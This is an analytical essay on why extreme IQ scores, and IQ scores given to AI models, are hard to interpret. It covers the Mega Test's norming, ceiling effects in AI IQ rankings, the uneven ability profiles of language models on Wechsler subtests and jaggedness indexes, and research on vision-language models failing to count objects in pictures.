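Small errors in the middle also grow in the tail. If the true spread above the mean were 15.5 points instead of 15, a sample of 2,200 would contain about 58 people above 130 instead of 50. That difference could easily be chance, so researchers could not distinguish the two populations with any ordinary norm sample. But the share of people above 160 would be about 1 in 18,500 instead of 1 in 31,574.

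### The Mega Test

Amateurs made the most ambitious attempts to measure IQs beyond the range of ordinary tests. In April 1985 *Omni*, an American magazine about science and science fiction, printed the Mega Test by Ronald Hoeflin, founder of the Mega Society, which in theory admits only one person in a million. On an ordinary test, the magazine explained, only one or two questions may separate an IQ of 145 from one of 150. A test for the very able therefore has to be hard enough that "geniuses will get average scores", according to the magazine's explanation as reproduced on Darryl Miyaguchi's website *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*.

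The test had 48 questions, half of them verbal analogies and the rest spatial and numerical problems. Readers could take as long as they liked, although Hoeflin suggested no more than a month. They could use reference books and pocket calculators, and they mailed in their answers. More than 3,200 people responded, and they averaged 15 correct answers. John Sununu, then governor of New Hampshire, got 44 right, which Hoeflin's norms converted to an IQ of 180.

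Hoeflin couldn't norm the Mega Test on a random sample because most people would have scored close to zero, and finding even a few one-in-a-million scorers would have meant testing several million people. Instead, Hoeflin used readers' self-reported scores on earlier tests. *Excerpt from a Letter from Ron Hoeflin on Mega Test Renorming* (1998) reports that the norms from 4 right (IQ 120) to 39 right (IQ 168) came from 222 reported scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Above 39 right, Hoeflin had to extrapolate, and "opinions vary on how that should be done".

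Estimates of the one-in-a-million score on Hoeflin's test varied considerably. *Omni* originally put it at 42 correct answers. Hoeflin (1987) raised it to 45 in a fourth norming. The sixth norming put it at 43, and by 1998 Hoeflin was leaning towards 46. Kevin Langdon, the author of a rival test, put it at 47 in an essay for the Mega Society. Langdon distrusted the curved line that Hoeflin had drawn at the top of the range, because there was so little data there and careless errors had such a large effect. With a straight line, 43 correct answers corresponded to an IQ of 172 instead of 177.

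Those figures use a standard deviation of 16, which puts a one-in-a-million score at an IQ of 176. With the now usual standard deviation of 15, it would be 171. Some of Hoeflin's readers had taken a test by Raymond Cattell with a standard deviation of 24, where the equivalent score would be 214. An extreme IQ therefore means little unless one knows the scale's standard deviation.

The most serious criticism concerns the data behind the norms. Redvaldsen reports that an earlier reviewer, Carlson, objected to norming an unsupervised test from self-reported scores. Self-reports do have some value. In two online surveys discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*, the high IQs that people reported roughly matched their reported SAT scores, although some respondents had relied on fake internet IQ tests. But the Mega Test correlated only weakly with established tests, at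 0.37 with the Stanford-Binet and 0.14 with the WAIS. Langdon's own norming, described in the Mega Society's *Reply to Rick Rosner on Comparative Statistics*, found an overall correlation of 0.36 with earlier tests across 98 pairs of scores. These figures understate the relationship, because correlations shrink when nearly everyone in a sample is very able. Even so, much of the variation in scores could still come from other things, such as persistence, a taste for puzzles and having a month to consult a thesaurus.

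Redvaldsen renormed the test differently, placing the 1,566 readers who scored 15 or more along the bell curve from an IQ of 137 upward, as if they were typical of everyone above that level. On this basis, Hoeflin's latest norms were 5 points too high at 20 right answers and 11 points too high at 40. Redvaldsen still thinks the Mega Test probably reaches the one-in-a-million level, at 46 or more right answers.

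That last conclusion seems too strong. On Redvaldsen's figures, people above 137 make up about 0.73% of the population. Even if the 1,566 readers were perfectly typical of them, they would represent only about 210,000 people, so the top scorer would be about one in 210,000 rather than one in a million. No reader in that group scored above 45. Redvaldsen also acknowledges that the readers were self-selected, "possibly with excess time on their hands".

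### What one more puzzle is worth

A test's ceiling and floor are the highest and lowest levels of ability it can distinguish. AI models have already reached some ceilings. When a psychologist gave ChatGPT verbal subtests from Wechsler's adult test, it got the maximum possible scores on Similarities and Information (*I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, Scientific American). A maximum score shows that the model's ability on those questions is at least that high, but a far better model would have got the same score.

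The highest score Mensa Norway's test gives is 145. Yet *IQ of AI* (Dogra, 2025) lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 on that test, and CryptoSlate reported a score of 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. Neither article explains how a model can score above the maximum.

The likeliest explanation is Lott's straight line of 3 points a question from *AIs ranked by IQ*. Lott used it to go below Mensa Norway's floor, but it can just as easily go above the ceiling:

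IQ ≈ 85 + 3 × (35 − 13) = 151

o1 got 25 questions right and had a reported IQ of 120, which implies slightly less than 3 points a question and would put a perfect score at 149. Scores of 147 and 150 are therefore about what one would expect from a model that gets nearly everything right. TrackingAI averages several runs, so the number of correct answers can include a fraction. For example, five perfect runs and two with one mistake each average 34.7 right, or an IQ of 150. An average of 33.7 right gives 147, so the two OpenAI models were about one puzzle apart.

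On the same line, a score of 145 corresponds to 33 correct answers. A person who solved all 35 puzzles on Mensa Norway's website would score at most 145, because the published scale ends there. GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 therefore doesn't mean it beat the best human performance on this test. The Visual Capitalist ranking that gave the same model 145 may have capped scores at that number, as Mensa Norway does.

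CryptoSlate adds that a score of 150 is higher than 99.96% of people's. That is correct for a bell curve, where 1 person in 2,330 scores above 150. But Mensa Norway would have to test a representative sample of about 23,000 people to find ten who score that high and see how many puzzles they solve. Mensa International offers a version of the test on its site and says it is for entertainment only.

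CryptoSlate also treats the rise from o3's 136 to 150 as a sign that progress is accelerating. At 3 points a question, a score of 136 means 30 correct answers, so the rise came from solving about five more puzzles. Any successor to GPT-5.4 Pro could score only about one point higher, however much better it was.

A constant 3 points per puzzle also has very different effects along the scale. One more correct answer raises a score of 100 to 103, and the share of people who score higher falls from 50% to 42%. At 145, one more correct answer cuts that share from 1 in 741 to 1 in 1,455. Near the ceiling, one lucky guess or one misread picture can make a result look about twice or half as rare.

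Guessing causes more trouble at the bottom of the scale. A random guesser averages 63.5 on Lott's line. By the binomial formula, a guesser has about a 22% chance of getting at least 8 right, which is an IQ of 70, but only about a 0.3% chance of getting the 13 needed for 85, so Mensa Norway's floor of 85 is sensible. Two vision models in Voronoi's ranking of June 2025 scored 60 and 63, which is no better than guessing. Those scores suggest only that the models got nothing useful out of the pictures, not that they reasoned like people with IQs of 60.

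### Order, distance and the end of the ranking

Extreme scores can still rank test-takers correctly if the test has enough hard questions. Even the much-criticized Mega Test offers some evidence of this. Hoeflin wrote a second test of the same length, the Titan Test, and 83 people reported their scores on both. The pairs of scores that Redvaldsen prints correlate at 0.86, so the people who did best on one test mostly did best on the other. Since the same author wrote both tests and gave people unlimited time for both, the agreement doesn't prove that either measures intelligence. But the two tests do measure something fairly consistently at a level where ordinary tests have no harder questions left.

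Better evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Very able 13-year-olds tend to bunch together at the top of tests for their own age, so the researchers gave them college admission tests, which are meant for people several years older. The children's scores spread out widely. Over the following decades, children in the top quarter of the top 1% earned doctorates and patents more often than those in the bottom quarter of the same 1%. Differences in ability evidently still matter far above 130, and tests can detect them. The researchers didn't need extended norms because they could compare the children's admission test scores directly.

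The distances between extreme scores are much harder to defend. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, whereas an interval scale has steps of equal size, like degrees on a thermometer. To compute an IQ, a test maker ranks people and then assigns each rank the distance from the mean that it would have on a bell curve. The scores are therefore based only on order, even though they look like an interval scale.

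Suppose a test counts how many words people know, in a country where the average person knows 20,000. In one version of this country, each standard deviation adds 6,000 words, so someone who goes from an IQ of 100 to 115 has learned 6,000 words, and so has someone who goes from 150 to 165. In another version, each standard deviation multiplies vocabulary by 1.3. The first person has again learned 6,000 words, but the second has gone from about 48,000 to about 62,300, a gain of more than 14,000. Everyone has the same rank in both versions, and therefore the same IQ, so you can't tell from IQ scores which version you are in.

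Reasoning ability has no agreed unit, so nobody can say whether a model that improves from an IQ of 135 to 150 has gained more or less than one that improves from 85 to 100. A straight line on a chart of AI systems' IQs is therefore not evidence of steady progress.

The ranking also has an upper limit. With a little over eight billion people alive, the most able person would have an IQ of about 195, because the bell curve puts 1 person in 8.3 billion above that. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, a level that the curve assigns to about 1 person in 10<sup>784</sup>. No population is that large, so the number doesn't correspond to any rank, and nothing a system could do would show that its IQ was 1,000 rather than 900.

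Some people have tried to use rarity as the measure anyway. The LessWrong forum post *what ai scores while we can still keep score* (2026) calculates a "Math IQ" from how few Americans reach each stage of school mathematics competitions. Six a year make the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, out of about 4.1 million people born each year, which gives a Math IQ of 170. About one in 8 million gets a perfect score there, which gives 177. Two AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026, so the post puts them at 177 or more.

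An advantage of this method is that anyone can check the counts, but they partly reflect the rules of the competition. Iceland, where about 4,500 children are born each year, may also send six students, and by the same arithmetic a place on its team would correspond to a Math IQ of only 145. Most people also never enter these competitions, so the counts leave out people who could have succeeded but never tried.

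According to the post, its method will stop working once no human can match the machines, and some recent AI results in mathematics, such as the disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture, may already be superhuman. If two systems can both do mathematics that no living person can do, they have the same rank among humans, even if one is far better than the other.

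## How a single IQ treats an uneven set of abilities

When AI IQ launched, one critic objected that AI models are "far too jagged" for such a score. Psychologists give people IQ scores even though people's abilities are also uneven, so unevenness alone can't be the problem. The objection depends on how uneven people's abilities are and how much more uneven the models' abilities are.

### Gaps between people's abilities

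The 70-year-old woman in Pearson's sample report scored 27 points higher in verbal comprehension than in working memory, a gap that at most 5% of people at her level have. But the 5% applies only to that pair of indexes. The WAIS-5's five indexes form ten pairs, so she had ten chances to show a large gap.

Carroll, Odland and colleagues (2011), in *Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population*, calculated how common uneven scores are on the previous edition, the WAIS-IV, which has four indexes. They simulated people whose scores correlated with one another as strongly as those in the norm sample. Of these simulated people, 49% had a gap of 15 points between at least two indexes, 35% had a gap of 20 points and 16% had a gap of 25. Single subtests varied more, and 78% of the simulated people had at least one subtest score three points below their own average, which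 is one standard deviation on the subtest scale.

Slaughter (2023), in *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ*, gives a higher figure. Psychologists call differences between a person's indexes scatter, and for many tests they consider it significant if the highest and lowest indexes are at least 23 points apart. Slaughter reports that scatter occurs in more than half of the norm sample for most tests. This is hard to reconcile with the simulation, unless some of the studies behind Slaughter's figure counted smaller gaps. If four abilities follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, about 42% of people have a gap of 23 points or more, which falls between the two figures. By any of these estimates, gaps of twenty-odd points are common among healthy people.

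Abilities also correlate less strongly in very able people. Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that correlations between mental tests are strongest in groups with low IQs, and psychologists who test gifted children often find that a high score on one index does not predict high scores on the others. This may be because a serious disorder can lower every ability at once, whereas nothing similar raises them all. The case for adding up the scores is therefore weaker above 130, where the two websites now place the leading models.

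### The dispute over scattered profiles

Psychologists have long learned from textbooks and test manuals to disregard the full-scale IQ when a person's index scores are far apart. The psychologist R. J. McGill named this rule the variability hypothesis. In a 2020 survey that Slaughter cites, 62% of 1,317 school psychologists said they followed it. If such wide gaps between index scores are as common as Slaughter reports, the rule would make the full-scale IQ invalid for about half the population.

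The main evidence for the rule comes from a 2002 study by Fiorello and colleagues, which compared 707 children with flat profiles and 166 with scattered ones. They split the variation in full-scale IQ into a part the indexes shared and parts unique to single indexes. In the flat group 89% was shared, but in the scattered group 61% was unique. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because selecting children whose indexes disagree naturally leaves the indexes with less in common. Other psychologists criticized the statistical method and objected that a follow-up study left out children with IQs below 80 or above 120.

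Defenders of the full-scale IQ have mostly asked whether it still predicts anything. In 2007, Watkins and colleagues found that the full-scale IQ predicted school achievement in 984 children, and that knowing how scattered a child's profile was did not improve the prediction. In a 2013 study by McGill, the full-scale IQ explained 39% to 60% of the variation in achievement among people with scattered profiles. The indexes explained another 3% to 33%, and they became more useful as scatter increased, particularly for reading. Slaughter studied 1,211 people assessed at a university clinic. Among the 616 with significant scatter, the full-scale IQ still predicted achievement well, and no single index added much to the prediction.

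The defenders of the total score seem to me to have the better evidence, but their studies cover school achievement, which is itself a broad mixture of skills, and people whose index scores mostly differ by a few dozen points at most. We can't tell from these studies whether the total would still predict anything for a test-taker whose index scores differ by 90 points.

### Two profiles with the same IQ

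An example shows what happens when the gaps get much larger. Suppose a test measures four abilities, and any two of them correlate at 0.5 in people, close to the average that Ilić and Gignac give for mental tests. Test-taker A is one standard deviation above the mean in all four. Test-taker B is exceptional at two abilities and very poor at the other two. The table gives their z-scores, with the equivalent on the IQ scale in brackets.

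| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (115) | +1 (115) | +1 (115) | +1 (115) | 4 |
| B | +4 (160) | +4 (160) | −2 (70) | −2 (70) | 4 |

The sum of four such scores has a standard deviation of √(4 + 12 × 0.5) = √10, or 3.16. Both test-takers are therefore 4 ÷ 3.16 = 1.26 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 119.

If a person had an IQ of 119 on this test, an employer who knew only that composite score could make a reasonable guess about all four abilities. Among people with that score, each ability averages 115, and 95% of them fall between 97 and 133 on any given one. For B, a guess of 115 would be wrong by 45 points on every ability.

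Statisticians measure how unusual a combination of scores is with the Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis. It takes account of which scores normally go together. Someone who is very tall and very heavy is less unusual than someone who is very tall and weighs as little as a child, even if each measurement on its own is equally far from average. For four abilities that all correlate at 0.5, the squared distance is

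*D*² = *S*² ÷ 10 + 2 × Σ(*z*<sub>i</sub> − *z̄*)²

where *S* is the sum of the four z-scores and *z̄* is their average. The first term measures how far the total is from the population's average total. The second adds up how far each ability is from the test-taker's own average.

A's abilities are all equal, so the second term is zero and *D*² = 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6. Each of B's abilities is 3 away from B's average of 1, so *D*² = 1.6 + 2 × (9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 73.6. The first term is the square of the composite's z-score, so it is the same for both. A and B differ only in the second term, which the IQ calculation doesn't use.

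If abilities follow a bell curve, the share of people at least as far out as a given *D*² is

e<sup>−*D*²/2</sup> × (1 + *D*²/2)

For A this comes to 81%. Most people's profiles are more unusual than A's, even though A has an IQ of 119, because hardly anyone is close to average in all four abilities at once. For B it comes to about one person in 250 trillion.

Some of that rarity comes from the two scores of 160, which are rare on their own. If the four abilities were unrelated in people, a profile as extreme as B's would occur about once in 23 million people. The correlations between the abilities make it about ten million times rarer.

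The exact figure of one in 250 trillion doesn't mean much, because nobody knows whether the bell curve holds that far out. Real people also have uneven profiles for reasons the curve doesn't account for. A brilliant historian who has gone blind would fail every subtest that uses pictures, and such people are far more common than one in 250 trillion. A competent psychologist would leave out the visual subtests and report the rest, rather than average those failures into an IQ. Lott did roughly the same for chatbots by describing the puzzles in words.

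### Wechsler's subtests and AI models

B is invented, but it was close to how real models performed in 2024. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave most of the WAIS-IV to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They turned the questions into prompts, and clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29. They left some of the examiner's instructions unchanged, such as telling the model to listen.

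Only six of the models could process images and take the perceptual reasoning subtests. These are the results for four of them, with percentiles in brackets. The last column gives the composite each model would have had if the three indexes correlated at 0.5 in people, and is not from the study.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
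| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (99) | 150 (>99.9) | 50 (<0.1) | 115 |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7) | 150 (>99.9) | 58 (0.3) | 120 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82) | 139 (99.5) | 50 (<0.1) | 101 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9) | 145 (99.9) | 81 (10) | 129 |

The study reported no full-scale IQs. A full-scale IQ on the WAIS-IV requires a processing speed index, and the researchers saw no faithful way to give a model the subtests for that index, which include copying symbols by hand. A composite would have been very misleading anyway. Gemini 1.5 Flash would have scored almost exactly average, although none of its three indexes was anywhere near 100.

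The six models scored 64 to 89 points higher on verbal comprehension than on perceptual reasoning. If the two indexes correlate at 0.5 in people, about 1 person in 100,000 would have a gap of at least 64 points in that direction. Each of the studies in the dispute about scatter can therefore have included at most a very few such people.

Scores were also uneven within the indexes. Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on phones, had a verbal comprehension index of 89, which would be slightly below average for a person. But that index combined the highest possible scaled score for general knowledge (19), a 4 for vocabulary and the lowest possible score (1) for explaining what two words have in common. The same model was at the 99.6th percentile for repeating digits in order and at the 2nd for repeating them backwards. Replacing the IQ with a set of indexes therefore only partly solves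 the problem, because each index is also a composite.

According to *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but often doesn't in AI models. One example is a word problem about a boy picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Similar additions made several models much worse at problems they could otherwise solve.

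The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Even then, the visual weakness was shrinking on some subtests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 1 on Figure Weights, which uses pictures of scales, and its successor Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10, the human average. But both models scored 1 at spotting what was missing from a picture.

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, reprinted scores from the earlier study but did not give the Wechsler test to newer models. They considered its ceilings and floors too restrictive, so they wrote nine harder subtests, called the AIQ Benchmark. The results are percentages of correct answers, not IQ scores, and there are no human norms. Two of the subtests are especially useful because they present the same kind of algebra problem, about balancing scales, in words and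 in pictures.

| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing scales, in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Balancing scales, in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Spotting what a picture lacks | 53% | 63% | 80% |
| Reversing a string of digits | 39% | 89% | 100% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models learned this kind of reasoning much faster in words than in pictures, that the ability to make sense of a whole scene "remained largely stagnant", and that larger models alone may not fix this. Their table supports only part of that. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 percentage points lower with pictures than with words, but the gap had disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models improved more slowly at spotting what is missing than at the other tasks, but scores did not stagnate, rising from 53% to 80%. The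 two newest Gemini models got every digit subtest right, including strings of 1,600 characters, so the new benchmark is already showing a ceiling effect too.

Researchers have also given newer models other clinical tests. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the examinee must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sorted 84% of the cards correctly in the easiest text version. That may be close to the best possible result, because examinees can only discover a rule change by making a mistake. A weaker model, GLM 4.6V, scored 34%.

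### A number for unevenness

If a composite score leaves out the unevenness, one remedy is to report it separately. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a two-step method for doing this.

The first is a jaggedness profile. For each task, they subtract the human average *μ* from the model's result *x*, divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, and cut off anything beyond a limit *C*, such as 3:

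*z*′ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*))

Without the limit, a single task on which computers are thousands of times better than people would swamp all the others. The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of these clipped z-scores across *N* tasks:

*J* = √(Σ(*z*′<sub>i</sub> − *z̄*′)² ÷ *N*)

A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has an index of 0. In the earlier example, A's index is 0. B's is 2.5, because the limit reduces the two scores of +4 to +3.

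Morris and colleagues work through two Gemini models as an illustration, using the school mathematics competition AIME and the colored-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8) | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
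| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks. It is also more even, because it gained more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z-scores, so it would have been quite different if Morris and colleagues had picked another pair.

The two human averages also come from different groups. The AIME is open only to students who have done well in an earlier competition, while the ARC-AGI-1 average describes people in general. If ordinary adults took the AIME, most would probably solve few or no problems, and both models would hit the upper limit of 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would then be 2.0 instead of 1.5, and Gemini 3 Pro's 1.3 instead of 0.9.

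Because of the mismatch, a model with perfect results on both tasks would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and therefore an index of 0.47. It would count as somewhat jagged even though it had no weakness on either task. The limit *C* can instead hide jaggedness. A model slightly beyond the limit on one task and far beyond it on another would have an index of 0.

Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of many people, which is smooth by definition, and they acknowledge that individuals are jagged too. Correlations between human abilities provide a way to judge the size of the index. If the two tasks correlated at 0.5 in people and had comparable baselines, about 1 person in 380 would have a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and about 1 in 15 would have one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro would then be no more uneven than many people on these two tasks, though this is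 little evidence about its other abilities.

### The argument against any single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a single score has a more basic problem than the lack of a measure of spread: no single quantity can rank AI systems and people by intelligence, except arbitrarily. They build on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which combine superhuman strengths with deficits that few humans have.

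Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. The more kinds of goals and environments a system can handle, the more general its intelligence. But there are vastly many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each should count. Someone could choose a set of weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but different weights, just as sensible, could give a very different answer. Finding a real general capacity behind all these performances could settle the matter, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists, even in people. For instance, they see no good reason to think that human vision, a very sophisticated ability, belongs to the same underlying capacity as solving verbal puzzles.

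The two invented test-takers show how much the choice of weights can matter. If the test maker counts abilities 1 and 2 double, A's composite stays at 119, but B's rises from 119 to 138. If abilities 3 and 4 count double instead, A's composite is still 119, but B's drops to 100. The weights hardly matter for A, and most people resemble A far more than B. This is probably why human IQ has remained in use despite a century of arguments about which subtests to include.

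A test maker could also choose an average that makes it harder for strengths to compensate for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which multiplies *N* scores together and takes the *N*th root. GPT-4 scored 100 in four areas of general knowledge and 0 in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80, but its geometric mean is 6.3. GPT-5 scored 50 in culture and 100 in the other four areas, so its geometric mean is 87.1.

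GPT-4's geometric mean should be 0, since one of its five scores is 0. The published 6.3 comes from replacing the zero with 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would give about 40. The same five scores can therefore produce 80, 40, 6.3 or 0, which rather supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel. A geometric mean would be even less suitable for IQ scores, because it needs a true zero and the IQ scale has none.

They argue that success on IQ-test puzzles correlates at best with one kind of cognitive capacity "in one species", so a high score can't show that a machine has the other abilities a person with that score would have. They also argue, against skeptics, that one absurd mistake doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that people lack it.

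Every average discards detail, but many are still useful. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and haircuts, which have no natural common weight. Statisticians weight them by what households spend, and the result is good enough for setting pensions and wages. Morris and colleagues defend their own index similarly, conceding that a single value loses information but arguing that it makes hypotheses about jaggedness easier to test.

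I think this reply works for a company that knows what it wants a model to do. The company can weight coding, translation and reading invoices by how often they come up, and the weighted average will help it choose a model. But that average measures how well a model suits that company, and another company would need different weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they say that generality is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. The reply doesn't support the stronger claim that a machine with an IQ of 130 is as intelligent, overall, as a person with an IQ of 130.

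The conclusion would be too strong if abilities in AI systems turned out to be closely correlated, because most reasonable weightings would then rank the systems similarly. Researchers would have to measure many models to find out, because philosophical argument can't settle the question.

Changing the weights in an index cannot account for tasks the index omits. AI IQ, for example, does not test clock-reading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model on ClockBench got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

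## Simple tasks that IQ tests leave out

Adult IQ tests don't include clock-reading either, because nearly every healthy adult can do it. An IQ score only expresses how people differ, and a question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help measure that.

### How test makers choose questions

Test makers try out more questions than they need on a trial group and record the share of people, *p*, who answer each one correctly. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the average score on the question is *p*, and the variance, which measures how much people differ on it, is

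*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

If a share p of the group gets a question right, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the group succeeds, 0.09 when 90% do and 0.001 when 99.9% do. Among 1,000 people, a question that 500 get right separates 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs in which one person succeeds and the other fails. A question that 999 get right separates only 999 pairs, all involving the same person, who may have been distracted. Test makers also check that people who get a question right tend to do better on the rest of the test, and a question that only one person in a thousand fails can hardly pass that check.

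Whether a question is useful therefore depends on who takes the test. Terman's 1916 scale had six-year-olds count 13 pennies because some children of that age can do it and others can't. The same task would be a waste of time for adults, but clinicians who suspect dementia ask patients to draw a clock because many people with dementia fail.

Wechsler's adult tests contain some very easy questions, which help measure people with intellectual disabilities. On several subtests, though, the examiner starts further along and gives full credit for the skipped questions if the examinee gets the first few right. This works well for people, because someone who can define a difficult word can nearly always define an easy one. But an AI system with uneven abilities could get credit for skipped questions that it would have failed.

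Suppose people average 20 correct answers on a test, with a standard deviation of 5. An AI system with 25 correct answers has an IQ of 115. The test makers then add ten questions like the one about pennies. Every healthy adult answers all ten correctly, so the average rises to 30 and nobody's IQ changes. If the AI system fails all ten, its 25 correct answers are now one standard deviation below the average, and its IQ is 85. With twenty such questions, it would be 55. Results from people can't show how many easy questions the test should have, because people's IQs are the same however many there are.

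### How people and models count

Counting pictured objects is the best-studied simple task on which AI models fail. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) begins with how children do it. A three-year-old who sees two or three crackers knows the number at once. Psychologists call this subitizing, and it works for up to about four objects. For larger numbers, people can estimate, as infants and animals also do, or count.

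Children take years to learn exact counting. They have to give each object exactly one number word, keep the words in a fixed order, and understand that the last word gives the size of the whole set. They also have to learn that anything can be counted and that objects can be counted in any order. Children who know all this still skip objects or count them twice when there are many or when they are scattered, though pointing at each object helps.

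In 2024, AI models that accept pictures as well as text could not reliably count a few simple shapes. *Vision language models are blind* (2024), among the best-known studies of this problem, describes 240 pictures of five to nine overlapping circles, arranged in two rows like the Olympic logo, and another 240 of pentagons. Models could count circles that stood apart, but had trouble when the circles overlapped. The researchers hypothesized that the models' vision was blurry, so they couldn't trace where one circle ended and the next began.

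Later studies suggest that blurry vision is only part of the explanation. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. They taught it to count up to 99 characters in text but showed it boards with at most 49 black stones. The model counted up to 49 stones perfectly but got every board with 50 or more wrong, even though it could still count 75 characters in a text.

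To find the fault, the researchers trained a simple detector to tell from the model's internal representation of each board position whether that position held a black stone. The detector's answers added up to the correct total for boards with as many as 120 stones, so the model had represented every stone. When the researchers hid the representations of a few stones, the model's count dropped by exactly the number hidden.

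Pang and colleagues also had the model judge whether the number of stones on a board matched the number of characters in a text. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the model perceives the stones and has some sense of how many there are, but can't turn that into the right number word.

The detector is weaker evidence for this than the comparison task because the researchers added up its answers themselves. The model could register each of 75 stones without knowing that there were 75. The boards also made perception unusually easy, because each stone exactly filled one of the small squares into which the model divides a picture. But Pang and colleagues found much the same fault, along with minor errors in perception, in Qwen3-VL-32B, a full-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

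Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, examined layer by layer how seven vision-language models count and traced their errors to the final step, in which a model converts its internal state into words. Retraining only that output layer raised accuracy by up to 21%. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports that open-source models can attend to the right objects and still give the wrong number, especially when other features of the picture compete for attention. Strengthening the models' attention to the objects improved the counts in both photographs and drawings.

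### Giving the model a finger

Jia and colleagues tested nine newer models on dots and photographs. For each model, they estimated the largest number of dots it could be shown and still answer exactly right at least 80% of the time. The table gives this limit for five of the models, along with their accuracy on two sets of photographs.

| Model | Exact range, in dots | Photos of 2–10 objects | Photos of 8–80 objects |
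|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 14% |

All nine models did well with up to about four dots, much as people do, but beyond that they had little in common. The two Gemini models could give the exact number of dots in pictures where most people would have to count for a minute or more, yet they got about half of the more crowded photographs wrong. People would also make mistakes with 80 objects in a photograph, and Jia and colleagues did not test people, so only the photographs of two to ten objects clearly show failures at a simple task.

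The researchers then gave the models a tool that draws a numbered tag wherever the model chooses, much as a child points at objects while counting. In one photograph of 25 apples, a Gemini model tagged 24 apples correctly, missed one and answered 24. The tags let the researchers see where a count went wrong, but seldom made the counts more accurate. On the photographs of two to ten objects, the tool helped four of the nine models, and the improvement was statistically clear for only one. Models that placed tags imprecisely often did worse with the tool.

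Some errors had little to do with visual perception. Grok 4.5's answer matched the number of tags it had just placed only 37% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5's only 51%. A child who understands counting knows that the total doesn't depend on where they start. Jia and colleagues had four models count the same objects in opposite orders. The smallest, Qwen3-VL-8B, changed its answer 51.5 percentage points more often when the order was reversed than when it repeated a count in the same order. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference was 0.7 points.

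Newer models do better on everyday pictures. The *Object Counting Benchmark* from Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision tools, contains tasks such as counting the screws in a labeled bin or the capsules left in a blister pack. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 got 92.8% right and Gemini 4 Neon got 92.3%. The steps between scores suggest that the benchmark has only 74 pictures, so the difference between those two models would be less than one picture. Roboflow gives no human score, and a person would need to count carefully in some of the pictures.

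### Humanity's First Exam

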